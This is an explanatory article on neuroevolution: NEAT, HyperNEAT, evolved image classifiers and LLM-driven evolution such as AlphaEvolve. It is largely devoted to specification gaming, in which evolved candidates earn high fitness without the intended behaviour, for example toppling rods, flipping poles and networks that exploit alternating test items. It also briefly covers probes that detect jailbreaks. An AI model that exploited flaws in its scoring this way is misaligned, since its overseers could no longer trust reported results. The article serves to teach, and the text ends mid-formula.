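# Genetic algorithms that evolve neural networks, and the unintended solutions they find

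## What is a genetic algorithm, and what does a fitness function ask for?

A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem by roughly imitating Darwinian evolution. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives each one a numerical score, copies the better-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. John Holland introduced the method in the 1970s. He designed it to study adaptation in nature, but most later work has used it for optimisation, according to *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021). Its applications include protein design, factory scheduling, financial portfolios and neural networks. Using evolutionary algorithms to produce neural networks is called neuroevolution.

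The fitness function is the rule that scores each candidate. The experimenter writes it, and it is the algorithm's only information about what the experimenter wants. A candidate that scores well in an unintended way therefore leaves as many copies as one that gets the same score by doing the job properly. Researchers have seen such results since at least 1994. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes of surprising outcomes from the people who ran the experiments, and many are of this kind.

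### The loop

Each candidate has two forms. The genotype is the encoded description, often a string of bits, that the algorithm copies and alters. The phenotype is what the program builds from that description and tests, such as a network or a robot's body. The algorithm makes random changes to the genotype but scores the phenotype, so flipping one bit may change the behaviour greatly or not at all.

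Risi, Tang and colleagues set out the standard steps in *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025). In outline:

1. Generate a starting population of genotypes, usually at random.
2. Build each phenotype, run it, and compute its fitness score.
3. Select parents, favouring those with high scores.
4. Combine the genotypes of two parents into new ones. This is crossover. In its simplest form the program cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the tails.
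5. Mutate the offspring by changing a few genes at random.
6. Replace some or all of the old population with the offspring and go back to step 2, until a score is high enough or the allotted number of generations has passed.

The course notes *Genetic Algorithms*, from Sarah Lawrence College, work through one generation by hand. The candidates are four strings of eight bits, and fitness is the number of ones. String B, 11101110, scores 6. D, 00110100, scores 3, C scores 1, and the remaining string scores 2, for an average of 3.0. The algorithm first draws B and C as parents and copies them without crossover, and a mutation then flips B's first bit, lowering its score to 5. Next it draws B and D and cuts both after the first bit. Swapping the tails gives 10110100 and 01101110, and a mutation changes a one in the first of these to a zero. The new population scores 5, 1, 3 and 5. The average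 has risen to 3.5, but the best string of the old population is lost. Many programs prevent this by copying the current best candidate unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism.

A genetic algorithm can select parents in several ways. In roulette-wheel selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the population's total fitness, so B, with 6 points out of 12, would have a 50% chance of being picked first. Truncation selection keeps only the top fraction of candidates. In tournament selection, the program picks a few candidates at random and the fittest of them becomes a parent. According to Vié and colleagues, a tournament among the whole population gives weak candidates no chance, while a small one lets some become parents by luck. Strong selection improves scores quickly but uses up the variety that later improvement depends on.

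### What evolves when the candidate is a neural network

A neural network is a set of simple processing units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold, and passes the total through a fixed function. In the notation of Yao (1999), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, a unit $i$ with inputs $x_j$ gives the output

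$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j - \theta_i\Big)$$

where the $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\theta_i$ is the threshold. The architecture of the network is its structure: which units exist, which function each one applies, and which connects to which. Two networks can share an architecture and behave quite differently because their weights differ.

The usual way to set the weights is gradient descent. The program calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. A genetic algorithm doesn't use that calculation. In the book's opening chapter, Risi and colleagues describe a simple case that starts with 100 random sets of weights for the same network. The algorithm tests them all, keeps the best 20, and replaces the other 80 with mutated recombinations of those 20. The genotype can also describe the network's architecture,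 and researchers are still working on this. *TRON* (2026), for instance, starts from connection patterns found in biological nervous systems and refines them by mutation and selection.

Gradient descent needs an error measure that varies smoothly with the weights, but Yao points out that a fitness function need not be differentiable or even continuous. An experimenter can include almost anything in it, such as the number of connections or the time a network takes to train. That freedom is a large part of the method's appeal, but it also makes it easy to write a fitness function whose consequences nobody has worked out.

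### Breeding and natural selection

Lehman and colleagues compare the fitness function to the judgement of a horse breeder, who chooses which animals to mate, hoping for faster or smaller foals. An engineer who wants a walking robot might measure how far each controller walks before it falls, and breed from those that went farthest. In both cases, someone wants a result and picks a criterion meant to produce it.

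Natural selection has no such criterion. Organisms leave descendants simply by surviving and reproducing. Some digital systems work the same way, with self-copying programs that compete for processor time or storage space, and the experimenter supplies no explicit fitness function or target. In *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, another chapter of their textbook, Risi and colleagues write that the striking difference is that neuroevolution is meant to solve a particular problem, "whereas biological evolution has no goal".

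Some neuroevolution falls in between, because it scores candidates in contests against opponents that are also evolving. But *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) observes that much of the field, including these contests, still judges candidates by fairly explicit objectives.

The difference matters because there can be a gap between what was asked for and what was wanted only when someone wanted something. No one intended a parasite to survive in any particular way, but a person who breeds a robot to cover ground may have no use for one that does it in an odd way.

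### An invented example

The following case is invented, but its components are ordinary. *Genetic CNN* (2017) encodes network structures as fixed-length bit strings, in which each bit indicates whether a particular pair of nodes is connected. Yao notes that fitness functions often include error and network complexity, since penalising complexity can yield networks that generalise better.

Suppose an engineer wants a small network with few connections that reads the sensors on a pump and outputs "yes" if the pump is about to fail. The network has five units, which form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. A string of ten bits records whether each pair is connected, so there are 1,024 possible strings. To score a string, the program builds the network, trains its weights and thresholds, and runs it on 1,000 test cases. Pumps seldom fail, so 950 of the cases are negative and 50 are positive. Fitness is the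 percentage of correct answers minus 0.5 for each connection.

One candidate has six connections. It catches 40 of the 50 failures and raises 20 false alarms, so it makes 30 mistakes and is right 97% of the time. Another candidate is a string of ten zeros. Its output unit receives no input, so the sum in the formula above is zero and the answer depends only on the threshold. Since nearly all the training cases are negative, training sets the threshold so that the answer is always "no".

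| Network | Connections | Failures caught | Percent correct | Penalty | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 | 40 of 50 | 97 | 3.0 | 94.0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 of 50 | 95 | 0 | 95.0 |

The empty network wins because it has the higher score. Both scores were computed correctly, and the algorithm has no bug. The six connections add two points of accuracy, an average of a third of a point each, but the fitness function subtracts half a point for each connection. Any mutation that deletes a connection therefore raises the score if it makes the network fail fewer than five additional test cases.

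In this report, the request is the fitness function as the algorithm receives it, which here is percent correct on these 1,000 cases, minus half a point per connection. The intention is what the engineer wanted, including requirements left out of the formula. Here the missing requirement is that the network should detect failing pumps, which may have seemed too obvious to write down. A fitness function is underspecified if it gives high scores to some candidates that the experimenter would reject. An exploit is a candidate that scores highly because of such a gap between the fitness function and the intention. Lehman and colleagues quote "you get what you select for", a rule that biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory have for this situation.

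Whether a candidate counts as an exploit depends on what the engineer intended as well as on its score. An engineer who cared only about the number of wrong answers and the amount of wiring, weighted exactly as in the formula, should be happy with the empty network. It would still win, but it wouldn't be an exploit, because the formula would match what the engineer wanted.

A careful engineer could make this mistake. The need to give more weight to the failures is easy to see with ten bits and the table in view, but harder to see beforehand. If the penalty is below a third of a point per connection, the useful network beats the empty one, and if it is above that, the empty one wins. A penalty of 0.5 doesn't look dangerous. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. They also find that experimenters often overestimate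 how well a numerical measure captures the success they have in mind. In a space far larger than 1,024 strings, nobody can list the candidates and check which one the formula ranks highest.

### Candidates need not aim at the score

The empty network is a unit that gives the same answer to every input. It contains no representation of the fitness function, the penalty, or pumps, so it could not have gamed the test. The program computed the score outside the network, after the network had run, and used it only to decide which genotypes to copy.

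The same holds for the network that drives the walking robot, which receives sensor readings and sends out motor commands. Selection keeps whatever weights carried the robot a long way. The network need not represent distance, let alone try to increase it. Selection does not rule this out, though. If a video game displays the score on the screen and tracking it helps, networks that track it can spread. But a high score is weak evidence that a network represents the score or tries to increase it. To find out, someone has to examine the network or test it in a situation where its usual behaviour no longer earns a high score.

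The search as a whole doesn't look ahead either. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution lacks foresight and intention, though their anecdotes, like most talk in the field, are full of evolution "cheating" and finding loopholes. This is convenient shorthand for some random variants happening to score high and leaving more copies than the rest. A candidate can therefore be an exploit without being clever or devious, even if it is only ten zeros.

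### Where the gaps open

In the pump example, the formula left out a requirement, which is the kind of gap in a score that people usually think of. Any part of the evaluator, meaning the code, simulator, apparatus or model that computes the score, can also let through something the experimenter would reject.

- The tests may be at fault. The formula may be reasonable while the particular test cases contain a pattern or a hole, so that a candidate can pass them without the ability they were meant to check.
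- A simulator may depart from the physics it stands for, through a bug or a rounding error. A candidate can then owe its score to the departure and fail in the real world.
- Hardware removes that problem and brings another. Real equipment has physical properties that the experimenter did not think of as part of the task, and a candidate may come to depend on them. It works, but perhaps only on that one piece of equipment.
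- The score may be a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Training a large network fully is expensive, so a search over architectures may rank them by their accuracy after brief training. The architectures that lead early need not be the ones that end up best.

These kinds overlap. The engineer with the pumps could keep the formula and change the test cases so that half are failures. If both networks behaved as before, the useful one would get about 89% right and score about 86, and the empty one would score 50. The problem came from the combination of the formula and the test cases, so the engineer could fix it by changing either one.

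## How does a genetic algorithm design a neural network?

The simplest way to evolve a neural network is to fix its architecture and use a list of its weights as the genotype. Mutation then works much as it does on a string of bits, but crossover often doesn't. For years this was one of the main obstacles to evolving networks.

### Competing conventions

A genotype has to list the network's hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, in some order, but the order makes no difference to what the network computes. So 3! = 6 different genotypes describe the same network if it has three hidden units, and more than 3.6 million do if it has ten.

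When two such genotypes mate, their children can be damaged even though the parents behave identically. Stanley and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* illustrates this competing conventions problem with the parents [A, B, C] and [C, B, A]. Wherever the program cuts the lists, swapping the tails gives [A, B, A] and [C, B, C]. Each child has two copies of one unit and none of another, so it lacks a third of what both parents had.

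The problem gets worse if the architectures also vary. The two genotypes may differ in length, and the same position in each may hold connections with unrelated functions. Some researchers gave up on crossover. GNARL, a system from 1993, evolved both weights and architectures by mutation alone.

### NEAT

In 2002, Stanley and Miikkulainen published a method called NEAT, for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies ("topology" here means architecture). To work out which parts of two networks correspond, NEAT records when each connection first appeared in the population, instead of comparing the networks themselves. Two connections match if they descend from the same original mutation, however much their weights have changed since.

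The genotype is a list of nodes and a list of connections. Each connection gene holds the two nodes it joins, its weight, a switch that turns it on or off, and an innovation number. A global counter assigns this number when the gene first appears, and offspring inherit it unchanged. If the same structural mutation happens twice in one generation, both new genes get the same number.

Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs and no hidden nodes. Mutation can then change weights or add structure. An add-connection mutation joins two unconnected nodes with a random weight. An add-node mutation switches off an existing connection and puts a new node in its place, with one connection into the node and one out of it. The incoming connection gets a weight of 1 and the outgoing one gets the old connection's weight, so the network behaves almost as it did before.

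Most rival systems began with random architectures, full of units that had never been shown to be useful. One remedy is to subtract points for size, as the engineer with the pumps did. Stanley and Miikkulainen avoided this because the right penalty is hard to choose, and because changing the fitness function may lead the search toward results its designer didn't intend. Networks that start small and keep only useful additions tend to stay small without a penalty.

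#### Aligning two genomes

The following pair comes from the NEAT paper. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 are inputs and node 4 is the output.

| Innovation number | Connection | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→4 | on | on | matching |
| 2 | 2→4 | off | off | matching |
| 3 | 3→4 | on | on | matching |
| 4 | 2→5 | on | on | matching |
| 5 | 5→4 | on | off | matching |
| 6 | 5→6 | – | on | disjoint |
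| 7 | 6→4 | – | on | disjoint |
| 8 | 1→5 | on | – | disjoint |
| 9 | 3→5 | – | on | excess |
| 10 | 1→6 | – | on | excess |

The table shows how the two parents' networks evolved. Genes 1 to 3 are the original connections. An early mutation, which both parents inherited, split connection 2→4 with a new node, 5. This switched off gene 2 and created genes 4 and 5. In parent 2's line, a later mutation split 5→4 with node 6, creating genes 6 and 7, and two more mutations added genes 9 and 10. Parent 1's line gained only gene 8.

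To cross them, the program lines up genes with equal numbers, without analyzing what any of the nodes do. The child gets a copy of each of the five matching genes from either parent at random. The other genes are disjoint if their numbers fall within the range of the other parent's numbers, and excess if they fall beyond it. Of these, the child gets only the fitter parent's. If parent 1 is fitter, the child has genes 1 to 5 and 8. If parent 2 is fitter, it has every gene except 8.

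#### Species

The same counts measure how far apart two genomes are:

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3\,\overline{W}$$

$E$ is the number of excess genes, $D$ the number of disjoint genes, and $\overline{W}$ the average difference between the weights of matching genes. $N$ is the number of genes in the larger genome, but it can be 1 if both genomes have fewer than 20 genes. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen used $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, $c_3 = 0.4$, and a threshold of 3.0, beyond which two genomes belong to different species.

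For the parents above, $E = 2$ and $D = 3$. Suppose their matching weights differ by 0.5 on average. With $N = 1$, the distance is 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2, so they belong to different species and would hardly ever mate. With $N = 9$, the distance is about 0.76, so they belong to the same species.

NEAT groups networks into species because new structure usually lowers a network's score at first. The new weights haven't adjusted yet, and in open competition the network would probably die out before they did. So each network competes mainly with others in its species. The program compares it with one representative of each existing species and puts it in the first species that is close enough. If none is, the program starts a new species with it.

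The program also divides each network's fitness by the number of members in its species, a rule called fitness sharing. The sum of these reduced scores is the species' average fitness, and the program allots offspring to each species in proportion to it, so a large species can't crowd out a small one just by being large. If 140 of 150 networks belong to an old species averaging 10 points and the other 10 belong to a new one averaging 8, the next generation will have about 83 places for the old species and 67 for the new one.

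### How well NEAT worked

The main test was to balance two poles of different lengths, hinged to a cart, by pushing the cart left and right along a track. The network had to keep both poles up for 100,000 time steps, or about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, it received the positions and velocities of the cart and poles. The harder version left out the velocities, so the network needed some kind of memory to make up for them. The table gives the average number of networks each method tested before it found a solution.

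| Method | Velocities given | Velocities withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | 307,200 | – |
| Conventional neuroevolution | 80,000 | – |
| SANE | 12,600 | – |
| Cellular Encoding | – | 840,000 |
| ESP | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT | 3,600 | 33,184 |

ESP is the most informative comparison with NEAT because it keeps the architecture fixed until it gets stuck, then restarts with a different random number of hidden units. On the easier task, it did as well as NEAT, within the margin of error. On the harder one, NEAT needed a fifth as many tests and never had to restart, while ESP restarted about four times per solution. Stanley and Miikkulainen found that the two methods progressed at similar rates when the restarts were left out, so NEAT's advantage came mostly from not getting stuck.

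The harder task needed a special fitness function. If the score is simply the time the poles stay up, a controller can earn it by jerking the cart back and forth so that the poles wiggle in the air, which takes no knowledge of their velocities. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues had foreseen this in 1996 and written a score that penalises it:

$$F = 0.1\,\frac{t}{1000} + 0.9\,f_2, \qquad f_2 = \frac{0.75}{\sum \left(|x| + |\dot{x}| + |\theta_1| + |\dot{\theta}_1|\right)}$$

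Here $t$ is the number of steps, out of 1,000, for which the poles stay up. The sum adds up the cart's position and speed and the long pole's angle and angular speed over the last 100 steps. If the poles fall within 100 steps, $f_2$ is zero. Most of the score depends on keeping the cart and the long pole still. A winning controller also had to balance the poles from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions.

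The new score was meant to force networks to compute the missing velocities. One of NEAT's solutions, which Stanley and Miikkulainen called clever, balanced the poles without computing the velocities separately. Its single hidden node had a connection back to itself, which let it track whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other.

Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT one at a time and tested each reduced version on the easier task. The averages exclude runs that found no solution within 1,000 generations.

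| Version | Networks tested | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed architecture, no growth | 30,239 | 80% |
| No species, random starting architectures | 25,600 | 25% |
| Random starting architectures | 23,033 | 5% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |

Growing from a small start mattered most. The effect of species is harder to isolate because new structure doesn't survive without them, so the version without species had to start with random architectures. That version was only slightly slower than the one in the row below it, but failed five times as often. Crossover, which made the innovation numbers necessary, helped least. Without it, NEAT still solved the task every time but needed about 50% more tests. Most of these rows average only 20 runs on a single task, so the ranking may not hold on other tasks.

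### CPPNs and HyperNEAT

NEAT uses a direct encoding, with one gene for every connection. That suits a pole balancer with four hidden nodes, but a network with a million connections would need a million genes. If the same wiring pattern were useful in a hundred places, it would have to arise by mutation separately in each.

An indirect encoding stores rules for building the network instead. Gruau's Cellular Encoding, for example, stores a program of cell divisions that grows a network from a single cell. Stanley later proposed the compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, which produces similar regularities without simulating growth. A CPPN is a small network that takes the position of a point as input and outputs a value for that point. Its units apply various functions, such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. A CPPN can draw a picture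 if it is given the position of each pixel in turn. Because a CPPN is itself a network, NEAT can evolve it.

HyperNEAT, which Stanley and two colleagues published in 2009, uses a CPPN to draw the wiring of a larger network. The experimenter first gives every unit of the large network a position in space. For each pair of units, the program feeds both positions to the CPPN and uses the output as the weight of the connection between them:

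$$w = \text{CPPN}(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$$

Say the inputs form an 11 × 11 grid and the outputs form another. The network then has 121 × 121 = 14,641 possible connections, but the genotype describes only the CPPN, which may have a dozen connections. If the CPPN computes a bell curve of $x_1 - x_2$, every output unit gets strong connections from inputs in nearby columns and weak ones from distant columns. A single mutation that widens the curve changes most of the 14,641 weights together.

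Researchers have used HyperNEAT to control legged robots and to evaluate positions in checkers. The drawback of its indirect encoding is that it makes some networks much easier to reach than others. Stanley and Miikkulainen had chosen direct encoding for NEAT partly because an indirect one can bias the search in ways that are hard to predict. HyperNEAT's bias towards regular patterns is deliberate, but it still affects which networks the search finds, and the fitness function alone doesn't reveal it.

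### Evolving image classifiers

By the mid-2010s, the best image-recognition networks had millions of weights, and gradient descent was the standard way to set them. Researchers used genetic algorithms to propose architectures instead. They trained each proposed network with gradient descent and used its accuracy after training as its fitness.

In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) evolved networks to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They kept a population of 1,000 networks and ran 250 computers in parallel. Each computer repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the worse one, and copied the better one with a mutation. It then trained the copy briefly, measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training, and added it to the population.

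The eleven mutations were chosen to resemble changes a human designer might try. One inserted a convolution, a layer that applies the same small filters across the whole image. Others removed a layer, changed the size of the filters, or added a connection that skips over layers. Another let the network train for longer. Children inherited their parent's trained weights wherever the shapes still matched, so training built up over the generations.

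The first networks had a single layer and no convolutions, and they performed very poorly. Over five runs, the final networks averaged 94.1% accuracy on test images, and the best reached 94.6%. When Real and colleagues turned selection off, so that networks were kept or discarded at random, accuracy was only 87.3%. Without inherited weights, it was 92.2%. The best hand-designed networks still did better, at 96.7%. Real and colleagues also tried three kinds of crossover, including one that joined two parent networks side by side, but none improved on mutation alone.

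A year later, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) outperformed the hand-designed networks, partly by searching a much more restricted space. Every candidate was a stack of small modules called cells. There were two types of cell, and the search could change only what was inside them. Each cell contained five combinations. A combination took two earlier results, applied one of eight operations to each, and added the outputs together. That still left about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to fill in the two types of cell, although many of them describe the same network.

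Their algorithm, aging evolution (or regularized evolution), is short:

1. Generate 100 random architectures, train each one, and record its accuracy.
2. Draw 25 members of the population at random.
3. Copy the most accurate of them and mutate the copy, usually by changing one operation or rerouting one connection.
4. Train the copy, measure its accuracy, and add it to the population.
5. Delete the oldest member and go back to step 2.

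The last step is new. Ordinary tournament selection deletes a poor performer, so a good network can stay in the population for the whole experiment. This method deletes the oldest network instead, so even the best one is gone after 100 more are added. Its architecture survives only through its children, which the program trains from scratch. Real and colleagues suggest that this stops a network that was just lucky in training from dominating the search.

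Each experiment trained 20,000 small networks and took 450 graphics processors about a week. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best architectures and trained them for much longer. The winner, AmoebaNet-A, correctly classified 82.8% of the test images in ImageNet, a far larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. A network of similar size found by reinforcement learning reached 82.7%, and the best hand-designed network in their comparison reached 81.5%. A version of AmoebaNet-A more than five times as large reached 83.9%, a record at the time.

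They also compared evolution, which they describe as "random search plus selection", with reinforcement learning and plain random search, running each method five times under the same conditions. Evolution and reinforcement learning ended at about the same accuracy and both beat random search, but evolution got good results sooner.

### Evolving programs

In all these systems, someone decides beforehand what a mutation can change. NEAT can add a node but not a new kind of node, and the search that found AmoebaNet could only produce networks built as a stack of cells. A program is a much more flexible genotype, since it can describe any architecture and the training procedure as well. AutoML-Zero, a Google system from 2020, evolved whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. But random changes to ordinary source code nearly always break it.

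A language model can write changes that are far more likely to run. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced FunSearch, which searches for functions written as computer code, and reported that it made new discoveries on open mathematical problems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* explains that the user supplies a program skeleton and the system evolves only the part that makes the important decisions. For instance, the skeleton might build a solution step by step, always taking the option with the highest priority, while the evolved function sets the priorities.

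FunSearch puts some of its best programs so far into a prompt and asks a language model to improve on them. It runs and scores each new program, and keeps the good ones for later prompts. To avoid converging too early, it divides the population into islands, groups that evolve largely on their own.

AlphaEvolve extends the method from single functions to entire codebases. Novikov, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a set of language models that edit code directly and receive feedback from one or more evaluators. In the account given by *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the cycle runs as follows:

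1. The user provides instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system draws earlier programs from a database and combines them with instructions from a pool of prompts.
3. A language model answers with a modification to the code.
4. The system compiles the new program, runs the evaluator on it, and ranks the result.
5. Only correct, high-ranking programs go into the database, where they can serve as parents.

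The database may use islands or MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds. For example, MAP-Elites might keep the best short program as well as the best long one, even if the short one scores lower. For step 3, Google DeepMind (2025) used two of its Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for better suggestions. The language models don't change during the search, so all the progress accumulates in the database.

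This is still a genetic algorithm, but it differs from the earlier ones in what its mutations are based on. NEAT adds a connection without any information about the task. AlphaEvolve's language model is given a description of the problem, which, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), helps it interpret the user's intent. It may therefore propose changes that it could never derive from the score alone. But the description's requirements affect which programs are selected only if the evaluator checks for them. The paper reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months discovering constraints they hadn't stated and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions.

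Crossover also returns in a loose form, because a model given several successful programs in its prompt can write code that combines ideas from each. The parent programs don't have to line up gene by gene, so the order of their parts hardly matters.

#### A search with its score written out

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with every step published. The problem is to place as many ones as possible in a grid of zeros without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that build such grids.

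Each program produces two grids. The first scores a point for each of the ones it contains. This score doubles if it ties the best total found so far and quadruples if it beats it, but a single forbidden pattern makes the score −1. For example, if the record is 115, valid grids with 114, 115 and 116 ones score 114, 230 and 464. The second grid may break the rule, and earns up to half a point for having fewer violations than expected for its number of ones. This gives some credit to programs that are on the way to a better solution.

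A phase of the search ran 100 iterations in about ten minutes. Cheaper language models did most of the work early on, and a stronger one did more later. The search settled three open values, including a maximum of 116 for an 11 × 21 grid, and matched four of the seven known values tested. Each grid size cost between $15 and $30. Two of the seven programs behind these results do little more than print a finished grid. That would be an exploit in many tasks, but it was fine here because Bhan and colleagues wanted the grids.

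### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Much current work evolves the code around neural networks rather than the networks themselves. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also sped up an important piece of Gemini's code by 23%, cutting training time by 1%, and found more efficient arithmetic circuits for Google's chips. Researchers outside Google can use open-source systems such as *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

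People also still evolve architectures, often for small networks with a special job. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) evolved probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to ask a second language model. They gave AlphaEvolve a simple existing design, the attention probe, which scores each piece of the prompt and takes a weighted average. In a very long prompt, the harmless text can outweigh the harmful part, and this probe missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

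AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 architectures in one large run. The two designs that Kramár and colleagues chose to test used roughly the same remedy, relying on the highest-scoring pieces of the prompt instead of an average. The researchers had independently come up with this remedy. The later design missed only 5% of the attacks in long prompts, and its overall weighted error was 2.5%, down from 3.5%, but probes designed by hand did about as well.

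The later design also did worse than the attention probe on three of the nine test sets. Its false alarm rate on harmless multi-turn conversations about security was 6.6%, twice that of the attention probe. It missed 11% of a set of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 2% for the attention probe. It also raised false alarms on 1.7% of harmless long prompts, while the attention probe raised none. The score AlphaEvolve optimised left out jailbreaks and harmless long prompts.

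## What evolves when the score can be earned without the intended behaviour?

AlphaEvolve's probes did most of what their designers wanted, despite the gaps in their score. In other experiments, the score left out so much that a candidate could earn it without any of the intended behaviour. One of the oldest examples involves simulated animals that were supposed to walk.

### Bodies that fall over

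In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Each creature was made of rigid blocks connected by joints, and its genotype described both the body and the neural network that controlled it. The network received joint angles and contact signals, and its outputs set the forces at the joints. Sims typically used populations of 300, kept the best fifth in each generation, and ran the search for 50 to 100 generations.

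On land, a creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during a test of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs that pushed or bodies that moved like snakes. Instead, as Lehman and colleagues recount, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over when the test began. Some also somersaulted, which carried them farther.

A simplified creature shows why falling paid. Take a thin, uniform rod of height $h$ that stands on one end. Its centre of mass starts directly above its foot. If the rod topples without slipping, it ends up flat on the ground, with its centre of mass a distance $h/2$ to one side. Over ten seconds, this gives

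$$\text{mean speed} = \frac{h/2}{10} = \frac{h}{20} \text{ per second}$$

A rod 4 metres tall scores 0.2 metres per second, the same as a creature that crawls 2 metres during the test. But the crawler needs joints and a network that moves them in a useful rhythm, while the rod needs no control. Any mutation that makes the rod taller raises its score in proportion, whereas a mutation that adds a leg may not raise the score until other mutations make the leg move properly.

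The test started each creature upright, which gave it the energy for the fall. A longer test would have lowered the score for falling. In a test of 100 seconds, the rod would score only $h/200$, while a steady walker would score the same as before. But simulating the physics already took most of Sims's computing time, and a longer test would have needed more.

Before measuring speed, Sims ran the simulation with no muscle forces or friction until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum. A tall rod now began the test lying down, so it scored nothing.

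With this change, Sims got creatures that crawled, hopped or moved like inchworms. Some rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air. This looks odd, but it was what Sims wanted, because he used "walking" to mean any kind of movement on land.

For swimming, Sims built similar precautions into the formula. It measured a creature's greatest distance from its starting point, so swimming in circles earned little credit. It also gave more weight to speed near the end of the test, so a single push at the start earned less than continued swimming. In a later contest, pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube, and Sims again let their bodies settle first, partly to stop them from winning by toppling onto the cube. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents a video with outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways. Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics,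 a separate problem that the next section covers.

### Two ways to measure a jump

Peter Krcah used a different simulator to breed creatures that would jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced a tower tall enough to score well without moving.

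If the jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it starts at 7.5 cm and reaches 14.5 cm. A uniform tower more than 29 cm tall has a higher centre of gravity than that without moving.

Krcah then changed the score to measure how far the creature left the ground. The new score was the greatest height reached by the block that was lowest at the start. A motionless tower would now score zero. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their jumps scored nearly ten times as high as before.

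Watching the creatures showed that they didn't jump, though their scores alone looked like a great improvement. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up into the air. The program recorded the height of the jump as the height of the block that had started lowest, which was the foot.

The table compares three creatures under Krcah's two scores and a third one. The numbers are rough and partly invented. The tower is 100 cm tall, and the pole is 70 cm long with a heavy head.

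| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest position of the block that started lowest | Highest position of whichever block is lowest at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Motionless tower | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Flipping pole | about 70 cm | about 70 cm | close to 0 cm |

Only the third score ranks the jumper first. It differs from Krcah's second score in when the program decides which block is lowest. Both scores can be described as "how high the lowest part gets", so it would be easy to write one while meaning the other. Sims used something close to the third score in 1994, when he scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part.

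A few good runs don't prove much about a fitness function. The first score usually produced real jumpers, even though towers could score higher, so someone who had run the experiment two or three times might well have seen no problem.

A better search algorithm wouldn't have helped either. Krcah's thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), extends NEAT to evolve bodies as well as control systems, and reports much better performance on every task tested. But if a flipping pole scores highest, a more effective search is more likely to find it.

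### Food and poison in alternating order

Sims and Krcah had to change what they measured or when they started measuring it. In the next case, the score measured success reasonably well, but a pattern in the test made the intended ability unnecessary.

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. They needed networks that could learn during their lifetimes which items were food and which were poison. The program presented items one at a time, and the network ate or ignored each one. Eating food produced a reward signal and raised the network's fitness, while eating poison produced a punishment signal and lowered its fitness.

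The researchers had foreseen one shortcut. If mushrooms were poisonous in every generation, evolution could build that fact into the networks, which would then have nothing to learn. So the program randomly reassigned the items as food or poison each generation.

High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no connections or internal neurons. They ignored most of their sensory input, including the input that identified the item. The researchers then found that the program always alternated food and poison. A network could therefore succeed by reversing its most recent reward, which made it eat every other item.

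One connection is enough for this, at least in a simplified version. Let $r$ be 1 if the network received a reward at the previous item and 0 if it didn't. The output unit has a weight of −1 on $r$ and a threshold of −0.5, and it eats when

$$-r + 0.5 > 0$$

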